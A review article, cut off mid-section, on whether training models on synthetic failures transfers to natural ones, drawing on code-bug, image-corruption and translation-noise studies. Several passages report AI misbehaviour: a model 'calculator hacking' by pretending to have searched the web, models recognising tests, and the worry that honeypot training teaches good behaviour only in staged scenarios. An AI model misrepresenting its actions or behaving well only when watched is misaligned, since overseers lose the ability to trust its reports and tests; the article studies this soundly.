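# Do models trained against synthetic failures generalize to the failures that occur naturally?

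## What is a synthetic failure, and why train on one?

A synthetic failure is an error, a corruption or an act of misconduct that someone creates on purpose to train or test a machine-learning model. A natural failure arises in ordinary use or training without anyone designing it. Developers blur photographs, scramble the spelling of sentences, plant bugs in working programs and stage temptations for AI agents, and train models on the results. They hope that training on synthetic failures also makes the model better at handling natural ones, which is called transfer.

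*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) examines both synthetic and natural errors in step-by-step solutions to multiplication problems such as 1234 × 5678. A script created the synthetic errors. In one solution, it took the correct line 9872 + 86380 = 96252 and changed the sum to 106252, as if someone had carried an extra one. The natural errors were those that models trained only on correct solutions made on their own, by mishandling a carry or a digit. The two kinds can look identical, but training models to correct the synthetic errors mostly failed to teach them to correct their own.

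### From random rules to a model's own mistakes

The difference between synthetic and natural failures is one of degree. The most artificial failures come from a fixed rule that alters a working program at random. People can insert subtler bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, to train OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code.

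A language model can also plant the bugs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried this with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. When told to introduce a bug, the agent changed 1.3 files on average. When told to add a feature instead, it sometimes broke an existing test by accident, and those bugs came from changes to 4.2 files on average. The accidental bugs are hard to classify as synthetic or natural, because nobody designed them but the researchers set the task and kept only the runs that went wrong.

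Real errors by another model are closer to natural failures. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models 448 mathematical solutions containing mistakes made by a language model. Finally, the errors can come from the model itself. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent's failed attempts to repair a program become new bugs for the same agent to repair.

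Researchers call data on-policy when the model being trained produced them, and off-policy when they come from a rule, a person or another model. A naturally occurring error is therefore off-policy if a different model made it.

### Why developers make failures on purpose

Natural failures are often rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) counted misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic, including "calculator hacking", in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a developer would have to search about 2.8 million conversations to find 1,000 examples, and would need a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing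 in a sample of one million.

Even where natural failures are common, nobody may know where they are, but someone who plants a bug knows its location and what it does. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which critique of a program was better when they had a description of a known bug. Without one, they could struggle to check an obscure complaint or notice what a critique had missed, and many answers had no severe flaw to find. Synthetic failures can also cost less to produce. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that naturally degraded photographs need collecting and labelling, whereas a developer can blur a photograph that already has its label.

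Some failures are too dangerous to wait for. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. By the time a developer had collected enough natural examples of this failure, the harm would be done.

### Four aims

Training on synthetic failures can serve four purposes that are easy to confuse. The aim may be to make a model withstand corrupted input, such as typing errors in a sentence it has to translate; avoid bad output, such as code with a security hole; detect failures, its own or someone else's; or correct them.

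Success at one of these does not imply success at another. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases from open-source software in which a programmer's change introduced a defect that a later change repaired. They gave eleven models the original task, with no hint of the defect, and then ran the tests for both changes. On average, the models completed the original task 60.7% of the time but completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time, so about three quarters of their otherwise working solutions failed the tests for the later change. When told what the defect was, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time, so they often wrote bugs that they were able to correct. Adding popular code-review instructions, which direct an agent to look for problems, did not raise the 14.8% rate.

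A model can also detect a mistake without correcting it. Some of the models that Wu and colleagues trained would flag a mistake and then write the same wrong line again. The ability to withstand corrupted input can be even narrower. Laugros and colleagues note that an image classifier that handles changes of colour may not handle a change of background.

### How models learn from failures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to imitate examples. An example that teaches self-correction might contain a flawed solution, followed by an admission of the mistake and the right answer.

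In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. CriticGPT learned this way, using code that contained planted bugs. It wrote several critiques of a piece of code, and contractors rated the critiques. A separate reward model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT then trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

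A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. The developer can sample the rejected answer from a model or make it by spoiling a good answer. The second method is a form of negative data augmentation, which uses deliberately damaged examples to show a model what its data or output should not look like.

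However it was trained, a model is later used on data that differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and data that differ in a way that matters for the task are called out-of-distribution. Wu and colleagues describe a driving system that had learned only from correct driving. On a real car, its small errors added up until it straddled the lane boundary, and it had little guidance on how to get back. The developers then shifted the camera's position at random during training and taught the system to steer back into the lane. Synthetic failures addressed a distribution shift in this case, but they can also create one, because the planted errors may differ from those the model will actually make.

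### Three ways transfer can fail

A synthetic generator may miss some kinds of natural failure, and its coverage is the share of natural failures it can produce. For example, one version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had planted.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, worked out how bad a gap in coverage can get, for synthetic training data of any sort. They divide real data into a part that the generator can produce and a part that it never produces. A classifier's real error is then the sum of its errors on the two parts:

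real error = error on the covered part + error on the uncovered part

Synthetic data constrain a detector only on the natural cases they cover. A classifier that is right everywhere and one that is right only on the covered cases get the same score on synthetic data, no matter how much more is added. So if coverage is 80%, a detector with a perfect synthetic score could in the worst case miss the other 20% of natural failures. Making the synthetic data look more like the real data does not remove the problem, since two datasets can be very close by the usual measures of distance and still not overlap. Even for covered cases, the guarantee weakens as the ratio of a case's frequency in reality to its frequency in the synthetic data grows.

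Odunlami and colleagues showed that the worst case can exist with real photographs by constructing a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of generated images but 99.25% of real ones. Such a classifier would not arise by accident, and among ordinarily trained networks, those that did better on synthetic images tended to do better on real ones too. The theorem rules out a guarantee of transfer for flexible models but leaves open how often transfer works in practice.

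A second danger is that the model learns an artefact, an incidental mark left by the way someone made the failure. When Wu and colleagues prompted language models to write flawed reasoning, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, so a detector could learn to spot only that admission. McAleese and colleagues checked for artefacts by training classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models had difficulty, which rules out an obvious mark, but larger ones did better, so subtler marks may have remained.

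Safety tests have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions. The same worry applies to training on honeypots, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. The model could learn to behave well only when a scenario looks staged.

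Transfer can also fail when the synthetic and natural failures match in form but occur in different contexts. Tsui put identical errors, some as simple as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. He then compared how often the model went on to reach the right result:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

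Across 14 models the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that the models corrected nearly two thirds fewer errors when the same errors were moved from the user's message to the model's own answer. A model that practises on other people's errors may therefore learn little about catching its own. High coverage does not guarantee transfer either. Wu and colleagues' script could reproduce over 95% of a sample of the models' own multiplication errors, digit for digit, but transfer was still poor.

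### What a fair test looks like

A fair test of transfer starts from one model and trains two copies, one with the synthetic failures and one without, using equal amounts of data and compute. It then tests both on natural failures that neither has seen. If the copy without synthetic failures gets less training, any advantage the other copy shows may come from the extra training.

If a model trained on planted failures is tested on more of them, its score may be a poor guide to its performance on natural ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors with test accuracy above 90% on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their alarms in real software pointed to real bugs. The rarity of real bugs can by itself account for much of this gap. If a detector is right 90% of the time on both buggy and sound functions, and one function in a hundred has a bug,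 only about 8% of its alarms will be correct, even if the planted bugs exactly resemble the real ones.

Few experiments meet every condition, though Sonwane and colleagues come close. They gave copies of one model the same first round of training, then trained each copy on 1,200 worked repairs, using a different source of bugs for each, and scored them all on real bugs reported on GitHub. But the first round already contained synthetic bugs, so the experiment compares kinds of bug and cannot show how a model would do without synthetic bugs. McAleese and colleagues did train critics without planted bugs, and these did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. That may have little to do with the bugs themselves, because they suspect that raters agreed less about code with no known bug, which made for a worse reward model.

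Test sets that look natural are often partly artificial. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to test translation systems on human spelling errors but had no translated texts that contained them. They collected real errors from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then substituted one for every word in clean text that had an entry in their list. This changed about 41% of the words in the French test set, far more than most people misspell. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT work were real ChatGPT errors, but only ones that a human reviewer had already caught, which made them easier for people to spot than the planted ones.

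Williams and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by taking the openings of real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. The transcripts looked like tests, and the model reasoned about being tested, at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

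## Does robustness to artificial image corruption predict robustness to natural change?

Researchers can test transfer on an unusually large scale with image classifiers, because hundreds of trained models are public and photographs are easy to corrupt. The results depend on which artificial change they compare with which natural one. A model's average robustness to many artificial corruptions poorly predicts how well it will classify a newly collected set of photographs. When the two changes are more alike, as with artificial and real blur, training that reduced errors on the artificial change has also reduced errors on the natural one, though by less.

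### Corrupted photographs and new photographs

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million training images. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions add noise (random changes to individual pixels). Others imitate the blur of a moving or badly focused camera, simulate snow, frost or fog, or degrade the image digitally, for example with heavy JPEG compression.

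The natural tests use unaltered photographs. For ImageNetV2, researchers repeated the process used to collect ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. Classifiers still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, although people find the two about equally easy. ObjectNet shows objects in a wide variety of scenes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. In one test the model classifies a single chosen frame, and in the other it must also be right on up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. ImageNet-A is natural in a weaker sense, because its makers kept only photographs that one classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

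### Separating robustness from accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 designed or trained to be robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so a high score on shifted images may reflect nothing more than a good classifier. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate the two properties, they defined effective robustness:

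ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy as f. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line through the standard models' accuracies, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On ImageNetV2, the line predicted the standard models' shifted accuracy from their ordinary accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00.

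Suppose standard models with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90% usually score 68% and 79% after the shift. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 79 = −3 points.

A second measure, relative robustness, compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the model f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If someone had produced the first model in the example by treating the second, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. It would be more accurate on the shifted photographs than its ordinary accuracy predicts, but less accurate on them than the model it replaced. A treatment is useful only if both the relative robustness and the margin over the predicted accuracy are positive.

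### Little transfer on average

Few treatments passed that test on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues then checked whether the models with high effective robustness on artificial changes were also the ones with high effective robustness on natural ones. They used two kinds of artificial change: image corruptions, including all of those in ImageNet-C, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to make a particular model fail. Leaving out the standard models, they obtained these correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship:

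| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in corruption robustness account for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Even at a correlation of 0.61, they account for only about 37%.

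A model can be much more robust to artificial corruption than to natural change. One ResNet-50 was trained on four of the corruptions in ImageNet-C: Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression. Its effective robustness was 13.3 points on ImageNet-C, among the highest in the collection, but 0.05 points on ImageNetV2.

Part of the reason may be that such training teaches a narrow skill. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on some corruptions and tested them on others, the networks improved mostly on the corruptions used in training. If a network trained on artificial noise still fails on artificial blur, it probably hasn't learned a general skill that it could apply to new photographs.

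The same ResNet-50 was an exception on single frames from YTBB-Robust, where it beat both the trend and its own untreated counterpart, with an effective robustness of 4.8 points and a relative robustness of 5.0. Training on JPEG compression alone gave 5.4 and 6.3 points. In both cases, training on artificial corruption improved robustness on unaltered images. The heavy compression of online video could explain this, but Taori and colleagues left the cause open. They also found that the gains did not recur across the other natural tests. The trend line for YTBB-Robust is less reliable than the others because the dataset has only 2,530 images and its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

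Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, helped with the changes between neighbouring video frames. Models trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense, since adversarial alterations and the changes between neighbouring frames are both small to the eye. But adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and this loss often outweighed the gain, so a model without it would usually have labelled the video frames more accurately. Among the ResNet-50 models, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

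Results on ImageNet-A differed from those on all the other sets. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than the ResNet-50 used to select its images scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Robustness treatments made little difference. The set's difficulty came largely from how its makers filtered it, so rapid progress on it is weak evidence of robustness to natural change in general.

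### Augmentation that helped with real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It introduces several new natural test sets. One consists of 1,000 blurry photographs, found by searching Flickr for an object's name together with the word "blurry". Another, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

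They also proposed DeepAugment, a new method of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images to the training set. DeepAugment passes each photograph through a neural network built to compress or enlarge images. During each pass it randomly damages the network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, so the network produces a distorted picture of the same object. They combined DeepAugment with AugMix, an earlier method that chains together simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a model trained with them is tested on corruptions it was not trained on.

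The table gives the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong with and without the two methods.

| Test | Standard training | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Artificial blur from ImageNet-C | 65 | 45 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 63.9 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 97.8 | 96.1 |

Errors on real blur fell by 7 points, about a third of the 20-point fall on artificial blur. Accuracy on ordinary images got slightly worse, so a general improvement in accuracy cannot explain the gain. The augmented model may have had more training overall, because it trained on two distorted copies of the data as well as the clean one, but if that explained the gain, accuracy on ordinary images should have improved too.

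The same methods barely helped on other natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on shopfronts photographed in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shopfronts in France. The standard model got 56.7% wrong. DeepAugment raised the error rate to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it to 55.4%, but AugMix had also slightly improved results on North American shopfronts. On clothing photographs that varied in the size, viewpoint, zoom and visibility of the garments, gains mostly followed improvements in ordinary accuracy.

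Their explanation is that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, such as an animal's fur pattern, and less on shape. DeepAugment and AugMix distort textures, which pushes a model to use other evidence. That helps when the natural change also affects texture or fine detail, as blur and paint do. It doesn't prepare a model for differences in architecture and signs, such as those between French and American bakeries.

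The two groups disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment models to their own collection. The ResNet-50 version, combined with AugMix, had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, which is consistent with what Hendrycks and colleagues found. But DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.35) between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R across all treated models. The correlation was 0.76 among models whose treatment was neither adversarial training nor extra data.

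Hendrycks and colleagues called their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given their own findings on shopfronts and clothes. Their experiments do support the narrower claim that distorting textures in training can help with natural changes in texture. That effect would be easy to miss when comparing an average over many corruptions with results on a test set that differs from ImageNet in ways nobody can fully describe.

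### Real snow, fog and darkness

A more recent study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to artificial corruptions. It examined semantic segmentation, a basic task in automated driving in which a model assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as road, car or person. The study took models trained on Cityscapes, which contains street photographs from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. It scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at middle severity, and on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

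The main score was mean intersection over union. For each category, this divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averages the results across categories. The correlation between models' average scores under artificial corruption and their scores on ACDC was 0.759. It was slightly higher when each model's score on its worst corruption was used instead of its average. Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions because artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute.

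The results for particular conditions were much less even:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its weak connection with night is unsurprising. It is more surprising that artificial frost predicted robustness to real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the frost corruption, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, may happen to affect models in a similar way to real fog. A corruption's name alone is not enough to tell which real condition it will predict.

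They correlated raw scores and, unlike Taori and colleagues, did not control for ordinary accuracy. Their models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), and a newer model may do better on both tests simply because it is better at recognising roads and cars.

This effect is easy to see among the standard classifiers in Taori and colleagues' collection. AlexNet, an early network, was right on 57% of ordinary images and 22% of corrupted ones. ResNet-18 scored 70% and 35%, ResNet-34 73% and 40%, and DenseNet-169 76% and 47%. None of these models had any robustness treatment, yet their accuracy on corrupted images rose with their accuracy on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 also rises with ordinary accuracy, so raw scores on corrupted images and on new photographs would correlate strongly even if robustness to one were unrelated to robustness to the other.

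Taori and colleagues believed they had found a case of this in earlier work by Gu and colleagues, which reported correlations of about 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness across video frames. When Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness instead, the correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.5. They also used more carefully cleaned video data, so the control for accuracy may not account for the whole difference.

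It is unknown how much of the 0.759 correlation in the street-scene study comes from ordinary accuracy. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, reports "some correlation" between segmentation models' ordinary performance and their worst score under corruption, though several models depart from the pattern. The benchmark used different images, but its result makes it reasonable to suspect that ordinary accuracy accounts for part of the 0.759. General quality is unlikely to explain all of it, because it should have raised the correlation for fog as well as for snow. To find out, researchers could subtract from both scores the value expected from each model's clear-weather performance, then correlate what remains.

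The missing control does not matter to a developer who wants to know which existing model will make the fewest mistakes in snow, because that developer needs the raw score and not the reason for it. Even then, testing on artificial snow is useful only if it predicts performance in real snow better than the clear-weather score, which the developer already has.

### Ranking models and training them

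The street-scene study by Agnihotri and colleagues also lists no models trained on corrupted images. Its correlations measure how well corruptions rank models, and a corruption that ranks models well can still be useless for training.

Of all the artificial changes that Taori and colleagues tested, the brightness corruption had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on that dataset. Training on changes of colour saturation gave a similar result on video. The trained model lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 points for an ordinary model, but it lost 18 points across neighbouring video frames, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

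A likely explanation is that a model never trained on brightness changes can do well on them only through some broader ability, which also helps with new photographs. Training on brightness changes raises the score without requiring that ability, so the score is no longer a good sign that the model has it.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping ImageNet-C's corruptions out of their augmentation, which is one reason to take their result on real blur seriously.

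The details of a corruption matter even for ranking models. Taori and colleagues used two versions of the brightness corruption, one from the published ImageNet-C files and one recomputed without saving the images as JPEGs. The first had a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2 and the second only 0.34. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, document the same problem between toolkits. Two widely used programs each offer a "Gaussian blur" with severity levels from 1 to 5, but they calculate it differently, so the levels don't match. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of models can also change with the severity of a single corruption, so an average over all levels can hide which model is better under mild or severe conditions.

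Becker and colleagues also argue that images that look alike can have different causes. Poor focus blurs objects according to their distance from the camera, movement blurs them in a direction, and a phone's image processing may smooth the whole picture evenly. They expect that a model that handles one of these may fail on another, though they did not train models to test this. Newer tools are designed to imitate the causes more closely. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) uses 3D Common Corruptions, a set that accounts for a scene's depth and geometry when adding blur or changing the lighting.

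Researchers can also use a camera to produce the variation. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the room lights on or off and with varying sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The photographs are staged, but their noise, darkness and glare come from a real sensor and real light. The researchers found that existing digital augmentations did not cover these changes. Adding the camera variations to the usual augmentations made models more robust to both the camera changes and ImageNet-C.

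Some evidence also supports using generated images for training. *CNS-Bench* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and generated images with gradual changes in conditions. The network improved on a set of real shifted photographs without a significant loss on ordinary ones. However, the comparison was with the original network, which had no further training.

### More varied training data

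Training on larger and more varied sets of real images, without artificial failures, helped on more of the natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' collection than any other treatment. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs had 1.5. These gains are small for the amount of data. In the best case, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

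More training data did not by itself guarantee effective robustness. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on parts of ImageNet, using as few as one thirty-second of the images per class in one experiment and as few as 125 of the 1,000 classes in another. More data made the models more accurate but did not change their effective robustness. This suggests that variety matters more than volume. The evidence is not conclusive, because no training set in these two experiments was larger than ImageNet, and volume might matter only in much larger sets.

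Varied training data may help simply because it already contains the "new" conditions. Results on ImageNet-R suggest this. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one large network got 57.5% of the renditions wrong after training on ImageNet, but only 24.2% when it had first trained on the Instagram photographs. Instagram has many pictures of drawings, toys and tattoos, which ImageNet's collectors had excluded. When the same group pretrained a smaller network on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled images, its error fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The gain from Instagram may therefore come from having seen similar pictures, with little transfer to unfamiliar ones.

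The artificial tests now have the same difficulty, because a model that does well on them may have seen similar corruptions in training rather than learned to cope with unfamiliar images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that ImageNet-C tested unfamiliar conditions when models learned only from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many recent models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, such as those in the LAION collection, where Li and colleagues easily found pictures with noise, blur, snow and compression like those in ImageNet-C.

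The LAION-C benchmark uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Across 58 models, scores on the older ImageNet-C benchmark had levelled off, while scores on LAION-C still differed widely. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. But the distortions had to be bizarre to be unfamiliar to models trained on web images, so they are less like the effects of weather or a camera than ImageNet-C's corruptions are.

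Taori and colleagues measured their correlations on models available in 2020, most of them trained only on ImageNet, so the correlations may not hold for models trained on data from the web. Researchers still commonly report results on artificial corruptions and natural changes side by side. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-C and three sets of unaltered images, and treats the two kinds of test as measuring different things. For vision-language models, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) notes that robustness tests still rely largely on artificial corruptions and adversarial changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) says that the robustness of such models to difficult natural images has not yet been rigorously evaluated, even for versions that developers have specifically trained to be robust.

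## When does artificial noise prepare a model for real noise?

Machine translation allows a more controlled test than photographs do, because researchers can list the ways people misspell words and choose which ones to include in training. Three studies trained translation systems on different artificial errors and got different results. These results suggest that artificial noise helps when it alters the input in the same ways as natural noise.

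### Scrambled letters and real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk trained systems to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They scrambled the letters of every word in one version of the training text, so that "noise" might become "iones". In another, they replaced one letter of each word with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, as in "noide". They then tested the systems on talks into which they had inserted real misspellings.

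The table gives the French results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Neighbouring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Neighbouring keys | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Both artificial noises | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
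| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Training on an artificial noise taught the system to handle that noise almost as well as clean text, but barely changed its score on natural errors. Results for German and Czech were similar. Training on natural errors worked far better, though the score of 36.0 overstates the benefit because the training and test errors came from the same list, so the system had already seen some of the exact misspellings.

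Transfer between artificial noises also sometimes worked in only one direction. A system trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.5 on words with two adjacent letters swapped, since a swap is a mild form of scrambling. But a system trained on swaps scored only 2.7 on fully scrambled words.

Belinkov and Bisk then examined about 40 of the German misspellings. Roughly 34% spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left something out, such as "sebst" for "selbst". The artificial errors in their study only rearranged or replaced letters, so they could not produce omissions.

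### Adding deletions and insertions

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) added the missing operations. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced or having two adjacent letters swapped. The program drew new errors on each pass through the training text.

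In the hardest test, every word that had an entry in a list of natural errors was misspelled, which changed 39% of the German words. The score of a system trained on clean text fell from 34.20 to 12.49. Adding noise to the training raised that to 23.34, recovering half of the loss, but lowered the score on clean text by 0.67 points. The same training recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. The Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers and included wrong inflections and colloquial forms. Random changes to single letters seldom produce such errors, which may be why Czech recovered least.

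Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German systems with one type of error at a time, and with every type but one:

| Type of error | Only this type | All types except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion mattered most, as one would expect if about a third of German misspellings are omissions. Leaving out swaps made almost no difference. Substitution alone didn't help, but removing it from the mixture lowered performance by 3 points, so the noise types must work partly in combination.

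The systems trained on a single type had errors in 10% of their training words, compared with 40% for the full mixture, so some of the rise from 17.39 to 23.34 may come from the amount of noise. The amount of noise cannot explain the differences within the right-hand column, where each system lacked one of four equally common types. The table is therefore better evidence for overlap than a comparison between the two studies, which also used different kinds of network and different amounts of noise.

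### Why social media was different

The same training did not significantly change translation scores on a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations. The French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and the English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6.

One reason is that Reddit posts contain few spelling mistakes. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in the collection are misspelled. When Karpukhin and colleagues put natural errors into 2.4% of the words in their German test, the gain from noise training was also small, at 0.22 points. The other reason is that the posts differ from formal text in ways that single-letter changes don't imitate, such as emoticons, new names and abbreviations like "catho" for "catholique".

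In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to imitate the noise in Reddit posts. Their French-to-English system was trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament and scored 14.42 on the Reddit posts. They first wrote rules that inserted spelling errors, grammar errors, swear words and emoticons into 100,000 parliamentary sentences, at rates based on the Reddit collection. Further training on these sentences lowered the score to 13.53. The rules covered the right categories of noise but, unlike real writers, put swear words in random places.

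Their second method used machine translation to make the noise. They translated parliamentary sentences from French into English and back, using models trained partly on Reddit, with a tag to request Reddit's style. They paired the resulting informal, slightly garbled French with the original English. Training on these pairs raised the score to 20.49.

This gain came partly from real data, because the models that produced the noise had learned from about 19,000 real Reddit sentences and their translations. Training the system directly on those sentences gave a higher score, 23.74. Training it on the artificial noise first and the real sentences second gave 25.75, so the noise did help. Part of that improvement may come from extra training, since a system trained on TED talks before the Reddit sentences reached 24.10.

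### Measuring overlap in images

The translation researchers judged overlap by looking at the errors. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured it. They took an image classifier that had trained with only the default augmentation and recorded how much each alteration shifted its internal features, averaged over 100 images. They then defined the distance between a set of training augmentations A and a test corruption c:

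d(A, c) = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖ for any a in A

Here f(a) is the average shift caused by one sampled augmentation, and f(c) is the average shift caused by the corruption. The distance is small if even one of 100,000 sampled augmentations resembles the corruption.

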